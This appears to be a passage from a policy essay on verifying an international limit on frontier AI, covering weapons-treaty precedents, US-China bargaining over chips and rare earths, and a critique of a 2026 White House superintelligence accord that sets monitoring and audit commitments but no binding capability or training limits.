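An international limit on AI won't hold if a government won't admit inspectors. Ho and colleagues expect countries to worry that inspections will expose secrets and that rivals will cheat anyway. They suggest automated monitoring that would check a training run without revealing its details. Earlier weapons treaties show how much depends on countries accepting verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. When negotiators tried to add inspections in 2001, the United States rejected their draft, partly to protect commercial and defence secrets.

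### American and Chinese interests

Kerry and colleagues describe cooperation between the United States and China on AI as tentative and narrow. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither wanted a machine to make such decisions, so both could accept this limit without giving up much.

They would lose more from a limit on frontier models, and the United States has already used much of its leverage. It has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so it can no longer threaten to. It could offer to lift the restrictions if China joined, but that would give its main rival the means to train bigger models if the agreement collapsed. It could also threaten to cut off Chinese companies' access to the chips they rent abroad. China has leverage too, since American industry depends on its rare earths.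 In October 2025 it announced broad new export controls on them, then suspended the controls after the two presidents met.

How much China would gain by refusing a limit depends on whether it can advance without American progress to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates, much as the Institute for Progress does, that China would be about twice as far behind without that progress to follow. Chinese developers learn from published ideas and proven methods as well as from distillation. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down on its own and probably keep its lead.

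If that is right, the United States could start without a treaty, and China would have less to gain by refusing to join one. But starting alone could also weaken China's reason to agree, because once American developers had slowed down, China would already have much of the safety benefit without giving anything up. It might then join only if doing so brought it something else, such as chips.

### When a standard replaces the limit

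Governments may also settle for a standard because it is easier to agree on, and then treat the matter as closed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

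These are useful commitments, particularly the outside audit. But the accord creates no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. The accord also doesn't prohibit a model from having any particular ability or set a point at which training must stop. A company could comply fully and still build the most dangerous model it was able to, provided it monitored the model and fixed the problems it found. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, so he was treating it as an alternative to new rules.

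The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Cihon's route depends on that step, and a government could commit to it in advance by setting a date. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the launch of Team Human, a public movement that goes further and demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

OpenAI's perplexity plan could fail as the accord did. If developers agree to publish their loss figures but never set a loss at which to stop, they will have a shared measure of how fast they are advancing but no obligation to slow down.
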